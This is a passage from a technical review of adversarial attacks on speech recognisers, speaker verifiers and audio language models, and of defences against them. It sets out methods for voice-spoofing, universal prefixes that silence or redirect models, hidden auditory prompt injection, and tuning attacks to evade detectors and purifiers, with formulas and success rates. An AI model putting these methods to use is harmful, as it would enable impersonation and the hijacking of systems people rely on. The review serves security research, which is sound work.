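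SMIA also starts with a cloned voice, which requires about ten seconds of the victim's speech. The attack converts the clone to a spectrogram and changes only its quiet parts, where listeners are less likely to notice. It silences them, fills them with values interpolated from louder sound before and after, or does both. Three numbers control the process: a loudness threshold that defines "quiet", and the mean and spread of the probability that the attack changes each quiet part.

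SMIA searches only three numbers, so it doesn't need a gradient. An optimiser compares settings that scored well with settings that scored badly and proposes new ones that resemble the good group. It runs up to 100 trials for each of the three ways of changing the sound, so an attack can take up to 300 queries, but it stops as soon as the system accepts a recording. Kamel and colleagues don't report the average number of queries.

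The table gives the percentage of attacks that got past a verifier and a fake-speech detector together.

| Verifier and source of speech | RawNet2 | RawGAT-ST | RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-vectors, ASVspoof 2019 | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| DeepSpeaker, ASVspoof 2019 | 59 | 71 | 30 |
| X-vectors, LibriSpeech | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| DeepSpeaker, LibriSpeech | 93.5 | 93.5 | 66.5 |

RawPC-Darts was the hardest detector to beat, especially with DeepSpeaker as the verifier. Kamel and colleagues explain that changes strong enough to fool this detector also damaged the voice, so the verifier rejected it. Interpolation alone always got past RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST when the verifier was X-vectors, but it succeeded only 5% of the time against RawPC-Darts. Adding silencing raised this to 84%.

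SMIA is more likely to succeed when it gets more trials, because it randomly chooses which quiet parts to change each time, even if the settings stay the same. If each trial independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 trials would succeed about 95% of the time. Kamel and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for SMIA and 10% for Kassis and Hengartner's attack against the same verifier and detector. But the older attack was designed for about six attempts, and they don't state how many it had in this comparison.

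SMIA's optimiser also gets little information if the system returns only a decision. Every failed trial scores 0 and the attack ends at the first success, so the optimiser never has a good setting to learn from. The search therefore amounts to guessing, and locking the account after six failures would usually stop it unless many settings work.

Kamel and colleagues also report 98% success against a commercial speaker verifier without a separate fake-speech detector. They don't say how often the same verifier accepted the clones before SMIA altered them, so the cloning may account for most of that success. Their over-the-air tests, which had 100% success, were simulated, and Ettenhofer and colleagues had found that simulations poorly predict results in real rooms.

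### Tests of commercial systems

In a 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues tested the claims of earlier research by running six kinds of attack against commercial voice interfaces and devices. They found the systems more resistant than that research had suggested. Adversarial examples made with white-box access to one model were ineffective against commercial systems, and playing attacks through the air was particularly difficult with the latest devices.

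Researchers give several reasons why query-based attacks struggle outside the laboratory. Estimating an accurate gradient takes at least 1,000 queries, and providers tend to restrict heavy use by one customer. Some voice assistants have no programming interface, so an attacker can't send files to them automatically. Companies also keep changing their models, which can disable an attack that once worked.

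ALIF and ZQ-Attack, both published in 2024, weaken the argument about queries. ALIF needs about 350 queries per phrase, well below the survey's figure of 1,000 for an accurate gradient, and ZQ-Attack builds its examples without contacting the target. ZQ-Attack also shows that transfer to commercial recognisers can work, at least when the attacker plans for it from the start. This is consistent with the failure of white-box examples in 2023, since Carlini and Wagner's examples also failed in Fang and colleagues' tests.

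Attacks that need fewer queries still face the other difficulties. Cheng and colleagues' ALIF needed 400 queries for each example designed for playback, and it worked best at very short range. With one loudspeaker in a bedroom, one assistant accepted six of seven commands at 15 centimetres but only one at two metres. In Fang and colleagues' tests, an older attack, KENKU, failed completely on one recogniser, and they suspected that the provider had updated its system. Both 2024 papers count a command as successful if the best of several examples works, so their success rates are higher than an attacker could expect from a single attempt.

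Independent evidence about commercial speaker verification systems has become harder to get. Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic testing. The researchers asked two smaller companies for permission and didn't get it. They still expect their attack to work on commercial systems, because these probably use similar neural networks and some return scores. This is plausible for a service that exposes its scores and allows hundreds of attempts, but an attacker can't infer from similar networks how many failed attempts a company will allow.

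## Attacks that need less computation for each recording

An attacker with white-box access doesn't need to save queries, but an iterative attack still has to start a new optimisation for every recording. Universal perturbations and generators, the networks that output a perturbation in a single pass, move most of this work into a preparation stage. For a target output t, the attacker prepares by solving one of these problems:

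$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,t)\big] \quad \text{(universal perturbation)}$$
$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(x,t)),\,t)\big] \quad \text{(generator)}$$

In the first problem the attacker adjusts the audio samples of δ, and in the second the attacker adjusts the weights θ of the generator G. A universal perturbation has to work whatever the speaker says, so it can't be tailored to any one recording. A generator can tailor the perturbation to each recording, but it has to run once per recording and work on speech that was not in its training data.

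### A generator that works inside a codec

Older generators such as FAPG output a perturbation for the waveform. The generator in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, from June 2026, changes the internal representation of a neural codec instead. The codec's encoder turns every 320 audio samples into one frame, so a second of speech at 16 kHz becomes 50 frames of numbers, z. The generator adds a representation of the target, e_t, to these frames and computes a perturbation δ_z. The codec's decoder D then turns the altered frames back into sound:

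$$\delta_z = \text{Clip}\big(G_\theta(z+e_t)+\alpha z,\,-2,\,2\big), \qquad x' = D\big(\text{Clip}(z+\delta_z,\,-5,\,5)\big)$$

The weight α is learned in training. The method skips the step in which the codec picks codebook entries, because that step makes the output change abruptly. Gradients can therefore pass from the attacked model back through the decoder to the generator. Training updates only the generator, not the codec or the attacked model.

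Against a speaker verifier, the training loss is

$$L = 1-\cos(v',v_t) + \lambda_1\max\big(0,\ \cos(v',v_s)-\cos(v',v_t)+m\big) + \lambda_2\|\delta_z\|_2$$

where v′ is the verifier's embedding of the altered recording, v_t is the target speaker's embedding and v_s is the original speaker's. The middle term is positive until the altered voice is closer to the target than to the original speaker by at least m. If the similarity is 0.6 to the target and 0.5 to the original speaker, and m is 0.2, this term contributes 0.1 before weighting. The last term keeps the change to the codec's frames small.

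The table gives the results for ECAPA-TDNN, the verifier that Bai and colleagues also attacked.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 9.32% | 2.06% | 0.08 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 99.60% | 12.43% | 1.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 99.95% | 82.64% | 66.20 |
| FAPG generator | 81.00% | 78.40% | 0.08 |
| Codec generator | 100% | 99.80% | 0.0035 |

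The codec generator did less well on short spoken commands, where its targeted success rate was 77.65%. An older conditional generator, CGAN, reached 93.56% on the same task. The paper suggests that a change to the codec's frames is too coarse to alter individual speech sounds in a one-second clip. CGAN took 0.0158 seconds per clip and the codec generator took 0.0067. Both times are much shorter than the clip itself, so most attackers would gain more from CGAN's extra 16 percentage points than from saving nine milliseconds. However, CGAN's training failed completely on speaker verification.

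### How fair is the comparison?

The iterative attacks in this comparison were weak. PGD ran for only ten steps, and each step was as large as the whole perturbation limit of 0.01, which left little room for fine adjustment. Carlini-Wagner ran for 50 steps, while Hussain and colleagues used 5,000 in their attack on WaveGuard. Longer runs would probably raise the success rates of both attacks but take more time, so the generator would have a smaller lead in success rate and a larger one in speed.

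The 66.20 seconds for Carlini-Wagner also looks too high. That is 1.3 seconds per step, compared with 0.2 seconds for a PGD step on the same verifier. On spoken commands the two attacks took about the same time per step, as expected, since each step needs one forward and one backward pass. At PGD's rate, 50 steps of Carlini-Wagner would take about ten seconds, and the generator would still be nearly 3,000 times as fast, instead of the reported 18,914 times.

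The attacks also had different distortion limits. FGSM and PGD could change each audio sample by at most 0.01, or about 330 units in 16-bit audio. The generator's limit of 2 applies to the codec's internal numbers, which have no fixed relation to loudness. The paper includes no signal-to-noise ratios or listening tests for any of the attacks, so the generator may have succeeded partly because its changes were louder.

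The paper describes training and test sets for the other tasks but not for speaker verification. The verification test used 251 speakers, and the generator may have seen all of them in training. The 99.80% result therefore doesn't show that the generator works for unfamiliar speakers, which an attacker would need in order to impersonate somebody new. Training the generator also requires the verifier's gradients, and the paper leaves black-box transfer and defences to future work.

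### When preparation pays off

Suppose that preparation takes T seconds, that an iterative attack takes t_old seconds per example, and that the prepared attack takes t_new. The prepared attack has saved time overall once the attacker has made more than N examples:

$$N = \frac{T}{t_{old}-t_{new}}$$

The codec generator's training time is unknown. If it were ten hours (36,000 seconds), the generator would take less total time than Carlini-Wagner on speaker verification after 36,000 / (66.20 − 0.0035) ≈ 544 examples. If Carlini-Wagner really needs only ten seconds per example, that number rises to about 3,600. For untargeted attacks, the sensible comparison is PGD, which took 1.98 seconds per example and almost always succeeded. The generator would take less total time than PGD only after about 18,000 examples.

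Real training times can be much longer. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a generator that disrupts speech recognition, which took about two days on eight graphics cards. The finished generator needs 0.014 seconds for each two-second stretch of speech, compared with 3.13 seconds for ten steps of PGD. Total computing time across the cards is the fairer measure of training, because eight cards could also run eight PGD attacks at once. By that measure, the generator breaks even with PGD after about 444,000 stretches, or almost 250 hours of speech. Measured by elapsed time, with PGD attacks run one at a time, it breaks even after about 55,000 stretches.

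Few researchers who test a defence need that many examples. A test on 100 recordings would finish sooner with an iterative attack, even a slow one. The calculation also starts again whenever the target model changes, because a generator trained on an earlier version may fail on the new one, whereas PGD computes new gradients on the current model. Generators are therefore awkward to use in adversarial training, where the model changes after every batch and the generator must be updated to match. Training a generator through a slow or randomised defence also raises T, because every training step then includes the defence.

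### One segment for every recording

A universal perturbation takes no computation to apply. However, early ones usually had to be aligned precisely with the speech, as Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. Their attack avoids this problem by placing a short segment of noise before the speech instead of on top of it.

This approach had already worked against Whisper, which can either transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. A setting that the attacker can't reach selects the task. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, looked for a segment a that makes the model translate even though it is set to transcribe:

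$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_j \log P\big(y_j^{translation}\mid a\oplus x_j,\ \text{transcribe}\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the segment plays first and the recording x_j follows. The targets were Whisper's own translations, produced in translation mode. The segment was trained on French speech with white-box access to the medium-sized model, then tested on new recordings.

A segment of 0.64 seconds with a limit of 0.02 switched about 43% of the recordings to English. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased the share to 62%, and a segment of 5.12 seconds with a limit of 2.0 reached 98%. The last step changed both length and loudness, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. If the samples are on the usual scale from −1 to 1, a limit of 2.0 barely restricts the segment, because it exceeds the loudest sound that an ordinary audio file can hold. On that scale, even 0.02 is about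 655 units in 16-bit audio, above the 500 that Hussain and colleagues call fairly perceptible, and the segment plays before the speech, so no voice masks it.

Whisper's output for each recording was either English or French, with almost no mixtures. A stronger segment switched more recordings to English but didn't switch any of them partially. Strong segments for German, Russian and Korean also produced English more than 95% of the time, though the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. In 167 of the Russian recordings, the output began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared only once without the attack. Whisper apparently processed the segment as if it contained those words.

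Ma and colleagues extended the method to two audio language models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. They trained segments that make the model end its answer before the first word. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the model then returned nothing.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
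| 0.64 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

According to Ma and colleagues, 0.64 seconds was enough to silence the medium-sized Whisper. They attribute the two language models' need for longer segments to their size, which is about nine times that of Whisper. The beam search settings for Granite-Speech also make the attack harder, because they favour longer answers while the attack aims for an empty one.

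The 3.2-second segment for Qwen2-Audio was trained only on English audiobooks and one instruction, to transcribe. It still silenced the model on 97% to 99% of recordings from three other English collections. It worked on 92% to 98% of recordings in French, Japanese and Chinese, but on only 74% in German. When the instruction was to translate into French, the rate on German fell to 59%. A universal segment can therefore work on speech unlike its training data, but an average success rate can hide large differences between languages.

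Ma and colleagues also trained segments to silence only some speakers. One meant for women silenced 92% of women's recordings, but also 15% of men's. One meant for men silenced 71% of men's recordings. A segment meant to silence Chinese but not English silenced 93% of the Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, although it raised the English word error rate from 5.6% to 14.9%. The attacker doesn't need to know who is speaking, because the segment exploits the model's internal representations of gender and language.

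### Making every recording sound like one command

To silence a model, an attack only has to make it output one token, the one that ends the answer. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* addresses a harder task, making Qwen2-Audio output an exact phrase chosen by the attacker. The perturbation is overlaid on the speech and limited to 0.02.

The attacker first has a synthesiser speak the target phrase and runs this audio through the model's encoder, which produces a sequence of vectors H. The perturbation then has to make any other recording produce nearly the same vectors. With h_i for the encoder's output on x + δ in frame i, the loss averages the mismatch in direction over all n frames:

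$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\cos(h_i,\,H_i)\big)$$

The language model receives the audio only through these vectors, so it should respond as if somebody had spoken the phrase. The attacker does not need the language model's gradients.

Average success rates for three target phrases, each measured over several test collections, ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. The collections included British, American and Australian accents and one-second clips. Success required an exact match with the phrase, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Training ran for 30,000 iterations per phrase, which would take roughly an hour at the paper's reported speed if the timed steps are the same as these iterations.

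Many audio language models reuse an open encoder such as Whisper's, so the attacker may already have everything the training requires. But one perturbation may not work on several models that reuse the same encoder, because developers often train the encoder further when they attach it to a language model, which changes its vectors.

### Speech that nobody has spoken yet

The codec generator is fast, but it can only alter a complete recording. It could run live only if the attacker controlled the connection between the microphone and the recogniser and could delay the audio briefly. An attacker with a loudspeaker in the room can't do that and has to target words that haven't been spoken yet.

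*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting trade-off. An attacker who acts at once can alter the whole recording but has heard none of it. The longer the attacker listens, the less speech is left to alter. A universal perturbation is the extreme case of acting at once, and an ordinary iterative attack, which needs the whole recording first, is the opposite extreme.

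Gong and colleagues attacked a recogniser that distinguishes ten spoken keywords. The attack could play five noise bursts of a hundredth of a second each, and only their timing mattered. The researchers first found good timings for each training clip with a slow search that had access to the whole clip and the recogniser's scores. They then trained a network to predict these timings from the audio received so far and to update its prediction every hundredth of a second.

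The live attack changed the recogniser's output in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the slow search. Both figures are for bursts at full volume, which a listener would notice, though Gong and colleagues say the bursts resemble ordinary loudspeaker interference. The live attack has to act before it has the whole clip, but this explains little of the gap. The network's timings were off by 0.114 seconds on average, mostly because it imitated the search imperfectly, and they would still have been off by 0.109 seconds if it had received the whole clip first.

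Chiquier and colleagues targeted whole sentences instead of ten keywords. Like the perturbations against voice cloning, their noise is meant to protect the speaker, in this case by preventing a hidden microphone from transcribing a conversation. Every half second, their generator takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of noise to be played half a second later. They trained it to cause errors on whatever came next in the training recordings, so it learns a pattern that works for many possible continuations rather than predicting the speech itself.

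The noise peaked at 0.8% of the speech's peak, or about −42 dB. It raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. PGD raised it to 100.9% with the whole recording available, but to only 20.5% when Chiquier and colleagues computed it on past speech and played it over later speech. When they swapped the generated noise between recordings, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so some of the effect is universal, but most of it depends on what the speaker has just said. The noise also raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser not used in the training, from 3.8% to 28.0%. Chiquier and colleagues also recorded the attack in real rooms, but they show only examples and give no error rate.

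### Guessing the next words

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) added a language model's guess about the coming words. The attacker listens for one to four seconds and transcribes what the speaker has said. The language model, Llama 3 8B, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A generator then combines the sound so far with the transcript and the guess, and outputs three seconds of noise. The attacker plays the noise only once, because it would interfere with any further listening.

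The attack raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, where the noise has 1% of the energy of the speech. A version of Chiquier and colleagues' generator, retrained for the same recogniser, raised it to 12.23%. Making the three seconds of noise takes about 0.6 seconds.

Xie and colleagues measured the 35.63% with no delay between listening and playing, so it isn't the result for an attack with a 0.6-second delay. The complete process takes between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds on a fast graphics card, and the language model accounts for almost all of that time. They also tested delays of half a second and one second. The table shows their word error rates, in per cent, averaged over the four listening times.

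| What the attack uses | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.0 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sound and guessed words | 27.9 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Past sound and the actual next words | 17.9 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| Past sound only | 15.6 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Nothing (universal perturbation) | 13.8 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| The complete recording (PGD) | 14.2 | 13.6 | 12.8 |

The last column is the realistic one for the attack with guessed words, because the process always takes longer than half a second. Individual results in that column range from 11% to 19%. The version that uses only past sound doesn't have to wait for a language model, so it can act much sooner and comes closer to its no-delay figure of 15.6%. On that comparison, the guess adds about 1.5 percentage points. A smaller or faster language model would shorten the wait and might make the advantage much larger.

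The second row is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack works by predicting words. With no delay, the generator did worse with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming speech than with a guess. Xie and colleagues conclude that the text helps even if it doesn't match what the speaker says. Chance in training could also explain part of the pattern, because they trained each version once per setting and the results are erratic. After three seconds of listening, for instance, the attack with guessed words caused 21% errors with a half-second delay and 11% with a one-second delay.

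PGD's result is suspicious too. PGD had the complete recording, the correct transcript and the recogniser's gradients, so it should have done better than any live attack. After 40 steps it did worse than several of them, which suggests that the optimiser got stuck. The live attack's better result is therefore stronger evidence that this version of PGD is weak than that guessing is useful.

Longer listening weakened the attack, with the error rate at no delay falling from 35.63% after one second of listening to 20.57% after four. Part of the drop comes from the test, because four seconds of listening plus three of noise require longer recordings, and the noise then covers a smaller share of each. The 35.63% can't be compared with Chiquier and colleagues' 80.2%, because their noise covered almost the whole recording and they tested an older recogniser.

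The noise also raised the error rate of HuBERT, a recogniser closely related to wav2vec 2.0, to up to 19%. It had almost no effect on Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the normal 4%. Xie and colleagues did not test the noise through a loudspeaker, where it would also have to work despite distortion from the room's acoustics and arrive at the right moment.

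## Whether efficient attacks still work against defended systems

Most of the fast attacks in the last two sections faced no defence, while the attack that beat WaveGuard took 5,000 steps for each recording. There is an argument that efficiency and adaptation conflict:

1. An attacker prepares a universal perturbation or a generator before knowing which defence it will meet.
2. To adapt it, the attacker has to repeat the preparation with the defence included.
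3. The published time per example therefore leaves out the main cost of attacking a defended system.

### What a fixed perturbation can survive

Some reusable attacks fail against defended models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a paper from June 2026, tested Muting Whisper, which places the same 0.64 seconds of sound before every recording. The attack raised the word error rate (WER) of undefended Whisper-small to 99.52%. On four adversarially trained versions of the model, the WER under attack was about 6%, almost the same as for clean speech. But the WER under PGD, which optimises a new perturbation for each recording, also dropped, from 61% to between 8% and 10%, so reuse can't be the only reason the prefix failed.

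Attackers can also prepare for distortions they expect. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained a prefix about one second long while simulating room echoes and background noise. Played through a loudspeaker, the prefix made recognisers add a chosen phrase to the transcript in 91.5% of trials. Steady white noise, which a defender might add, barely reduced its success because the training had included such noise. Short clicks over the prefix reduced its success noticeably, and the training had not included them. Liu and colleagues discuss most other defences without testing them.

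Reusing a prefix also gives the defender a repeated sound to look for. Liu and colleagues point out that a service could find it by comparing the first second of many recordings. But they shaped their prefixes to resemble everyday sounds such as notification tones, so this check might also flag harmless recordings.

A universal perturbation may also be too loud already for an attacker to adapt it to a defense. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes universal attacks as trading effectiveness on each recording for scale. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 clips to prepare one perturbation that disrupts transcription and impersonates a chosen speaker at the same time. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was −6.96 dB, so the noise had about five times as much energy as the speech. Part of that loudness comes from attacking two tasks and several unseen models at once. In the same comparison,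 a universal attack on speaker recognition alone was much quieter, with an SNR of 21.73 dB. Still, WaveGuard's best transformations forced attackers to make the perturbation almost 30 times larger, and a perturbation that is already louder than the speech can't grow that much.

### Preparing an attack again

Preparing an attack through a defence takes longer, but so does optimising each recording through it. If the defence makes every step ten times as slow, both take ten times as long, so preparation saves time overall after almost the same number of recordings as without the defence.

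Frequent changes to the defence make a prepared attack less efficient. In the earlier example, ten hours of preparation saved time overall only after about 544 recordings. If the defender changes the defence after every 500 recordings and the old preparation stops working, the iterative attack always takes less time. If the defence stays the same for a year, the attacker can prepare once with the defence included and reuse the result.

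Query-based attacks need no such preparation, because the replies come from the defended system. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested this with the black-box attack FAKEBOB. When FAKEBOB queried a system that compressed audio at a constant bit rate, accuracy was 53.3 percentage points lower with AAC, and 16.9 points lower with MP3, than when the attack ignored the compression.

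Randomised defences were much harder for FAKEBOB to beat. One system combined adversarial training with FeCo, a defence that merges similar frames, grouping them partly at random. Its accuracy stayed at 98%, the same as on clean speech, even when the researchers increased the number of samples per gradient estimate to 300. An attacker using fewer queries would have even less information.

Published attack times tend to leave out preparation, as with the codec generator in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) gives short launch time as an advantage of universal perturbations, but that time excludes the work of optimising them over the whole training set. This criticism doesn't apply to attacks that use existing networks and need no preparation of their own.

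### The feature-vocoder attack

The main attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* needs no preparation of this kind. It changes a numerical description of the speech and then generates new audio from it. A public network, WavLM-Large, turns the recording x into features E(x), which describe the speech in each frame. The attacker adds a perturbation δ_q to the features, and a vocoder V, a network that turns features into sound, produces the adversarial example:

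$$x' = V\big(E(x)+\delta_q\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta_q\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

The attack is untargeted and keeps both networks fixed. Over 50 steps, it makes the correct transcript less likely on Whisper-small, while penalising features that jump between frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz. Without the term that causes transcription errors, the generated audio had a WER of 6.6%, so resynthesis alone did little damage.

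The table gives Whisper-small's WER on English speech, in per cent. VMI-FGSM is an attack related to PGD and designed to transfer better between models. The adversarial training column shows one of four versions, and the feature-vocoder attack did about equally well against all four.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
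| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 6.45 | 6.76 | 6.17 | 4.80 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 16.28 | 15.47 | 8.38 | 45.62 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29 | 42.04 | 55.36 | 42.38 | 78.34 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 | 7.52 | 7.62 | 6.80 | 79.52 |
| Feature-vocoder | 75.43 | 71.26 | 68.39 | 57.03 | 70.86 | 78.60 |

The feature-vocoder attack led the other attacks most clearly against adversarial training and AudioPure. It also succeeded against PVP Vote, a voting defence, but two of the other attacks did about as well. Against WaveGuard, it beat VMI-FGSM by less than two points. WaveGuard is also a detector, and WER doesn't measure how often it would have flagged the examples.

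The comparison was reasonably fair to the other attacks. Every iterative attack ran for 50 steps, and the researchers chose the settings that caused the most errors on Whisper-small while keeping three automatic speech-quality scores at 2.5 or above. The feature-vocoder attack scored 2.95 on DNSMOS, 3.53 on NISQA and 3.59 on UTMOS, compared with 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for clean speech. VMI-FGSM scored 2.76, 2.52 and 2.53. Ten volunteers found 86% of the feature-vocoder examples indistinguishable from the originals, and their transcripts of the examples had a WER of 5.47%.

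The researchers also used Whisper-small to build the examples, so the table doesn't show how well they transfer to a different recogniser. The WER was 52.96% on undefended Whisper-large, about 40% on HuBERT and about 42% on wav2vec 2.0. The last two have a different design from Whisper. The attack also outperformed the others against adversarial training and AudioPure in Mandarin, but some of the Mandarin figures look wrong. With AudioPure, for example, the character error rate was 27.67% on clean speech but only 5.96% under Muting Whisper.

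Generating adversarial examples for 999 recordings took 2.8 hours on one graphics card, or about ten seconds each. The attack never runs the defence, so a slow purifier doesn't slow it down.

The feature-vocoder attack is not adaptive, because the researchers didn't use any of the defences to optimise the examples or choose the settings. However, they chose to perturb features because existing defences are designed for noise added to the waveform. Their knowledge of defences influenced the method but not the optimisation, as with the high-confidence images that Athalye and colleagues used to beat a detector.

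The result is damaging to AudioPure because the attacker needs no access to the purifier. It is less damaging to adversarial training, which aims to protect against small changes to the waveform. Resynthesis can change individual audio samples by much more than the training allowed, even if the speech sounds almost the same.

The attack shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid the extra work of adapting to a defence. But it still optimises each recording separately, so it doesn't show that a reusable attack can do the same. The codec generator also perturbs an internal representation and is much faster, but it has not been tested against a defence.

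### Hidden instructions in long recordings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, measured how the length of a recording affects an attack's computing time and success rate. They optimised only a 15-second segment of each recording. As the recordings lengthened from one minute to ten, the time needed per recording on two graphics cards rose from 32 to 107 minutes, and the success rate fell from 97% to 58%. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised the success rate on the ten-minute recordings to 89%.

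Most of the extra time went on processing the parts of the recording that the attack left unchanged. A defence adds time in a similar way, however small the perturbation is.

Several defences did little against adversarial examples that were not designed to evade them. A warning in the model's instructions lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six attack goals. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to check its own answers, it caught 28% of the attacks. WaveGuard's AUC was below 0.6, but the team had replaced its comparison of transcripts with a comparison of output scores, because the model answers in free text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well WaveGuard performs on speech recognition.

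A detector based on the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, caught 93% of attacks. Chen and colleagues then changed one setting in the attack to make the attention pattern less unusual. The detector caught only 69% of the new examples, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points. This adaptation took little computation because it needed no gradient through the detector. Adding the detector's score to the attack's loss might evade the detector more often, but would take more work.

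### Making adaptive attacks cheaper

Roh and colleagues optimised their attack for five compression settings by choosing one at random at each step, which took a fifth of the computation needed to average over all five. At low bit rates, this attack succeeded up to 60% of the time, while an attack prepared without compression never succeeded. They didn't test whether averaging over all five settings would have worked better.

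In the earlier example, one noisy draw gives the right sign for an audio sample 58% of the time, and averaging 15 draws raises this to 78%. If the true gradient stays the same, 15 steps with one draw each move the sample an average of 2.4 steps in the right direction, compared with 0.56 of a step for a single step based on 15 draws. The single-draw steps scatter more, so an attacker could use them first and average more draws near the end. No published speech study seems to have tested such a schedule against a purifier.

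Substituting the identity function for the defence works better against some defences than others. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, attacks using this substitute overcame AAC and MP3 compression at a variable bit rate with little extra noise. At a constant bit rate, which changes the audio more, the substitute didn't help attacks with a perturbation limit. An attack without a limit still worked, but its noise had roughly 70 to 100 times as much energy as when it ignored the defence.

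Success also depends on the kind of perturbation. Roh and colleagues used the identity substitute to attack an audio language model through Opus compression. Perturbations in a neural codec's representation succeeded 80% to 88% of the time at 64 kilobits per second and above, while waveform perturbations at about the same SNR never exceeded 26%. The codec perturbations had more of their energy below 4,000 Hz, where Opus preserves more detail. They also succeeded in 74% to 90% of tests with MP3, which the attack was not designed for, but in only 2% with AAC. On another model, they succeeded in 54% to 66% of tests with AAC.

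An attacker who uses an identity substitute must still run the real defence forwards at every step. To save that time too, the attacker could train a small network to imitate a purifier, use it for most steps, and occasionally check the result against the real purifier. Räber and colleagues trained imitation networks for image compressors, but there appears to be no speech study of this approach for purifiers.

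Roh and colleagues ran the first 300 of their attack's 1,000 steps without compression, then included it in every other step, because including it from the start made the optimisation unstable. The attack therefore ran the compressor 350 times instead of 1,000. If a defence takes nine times as long to run as the model, the same schedule would cut the attack's total time by about 59%.

An existing adversarial perturbation usually needs more optimisation to work against a new defence. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, one attack made an example without the FeCo defence, then repeated its frames so that FeCo would compress them back to the original sequence. This attack did worse than one that averaged gradients through FeCo, because FeCo's random choices changed the order of the frames. No speech study seems to have measured how much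 time an attacker saves by adapting an old universal perturbation to a new defence instead of making a new one.

**Training a generator through the defence.** The attacker could include the defence g, with random draw r, in the generator's training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[L\big(f(g_r(x+G_\theta(x,t))),\,t\big)\big]$$

Each recording in a training batch can use its own random draw, so a batch of 32 recordings averages over 32 draws without running the defence more than once per recording. Training could still be slow, because the light stage of Kayhan and Yan's purifier takes about six seconds. At that speed, 100,000 training examples would take almost seven days on one graphics card, even without computing gradients. The finished generator would be as fast as before. No published speech study appears to have trained a generator through a purifier or detector, so nobody knows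 whether the generator would succeed often enough to justify the training.

### What a comparable test would report

To compare attacks on defended systems, readers need the following information:

- what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether they used this knowledge to choose the method, tune its settings or optimise the examples
- the number of queries to the defended system, including those spent on failed examples
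- the preparation time and hardware, and whether the preparation included the defence
- the time per example, the number of steps, and how many times each step runs the defence
- the distortion, with a listening test if the attack resynthesises the audio
- the success rate and its criterion, with and without the defence, and the defended system's error rate on clean speech

For a reusable attack, researchers should also change the defence and test the old perturbation or generator before preparing a new one. The drop in success would show how well the original preparation carries over to the changed defence. They should then measure how long it takes to adapt the attack until it regains its old success rate.
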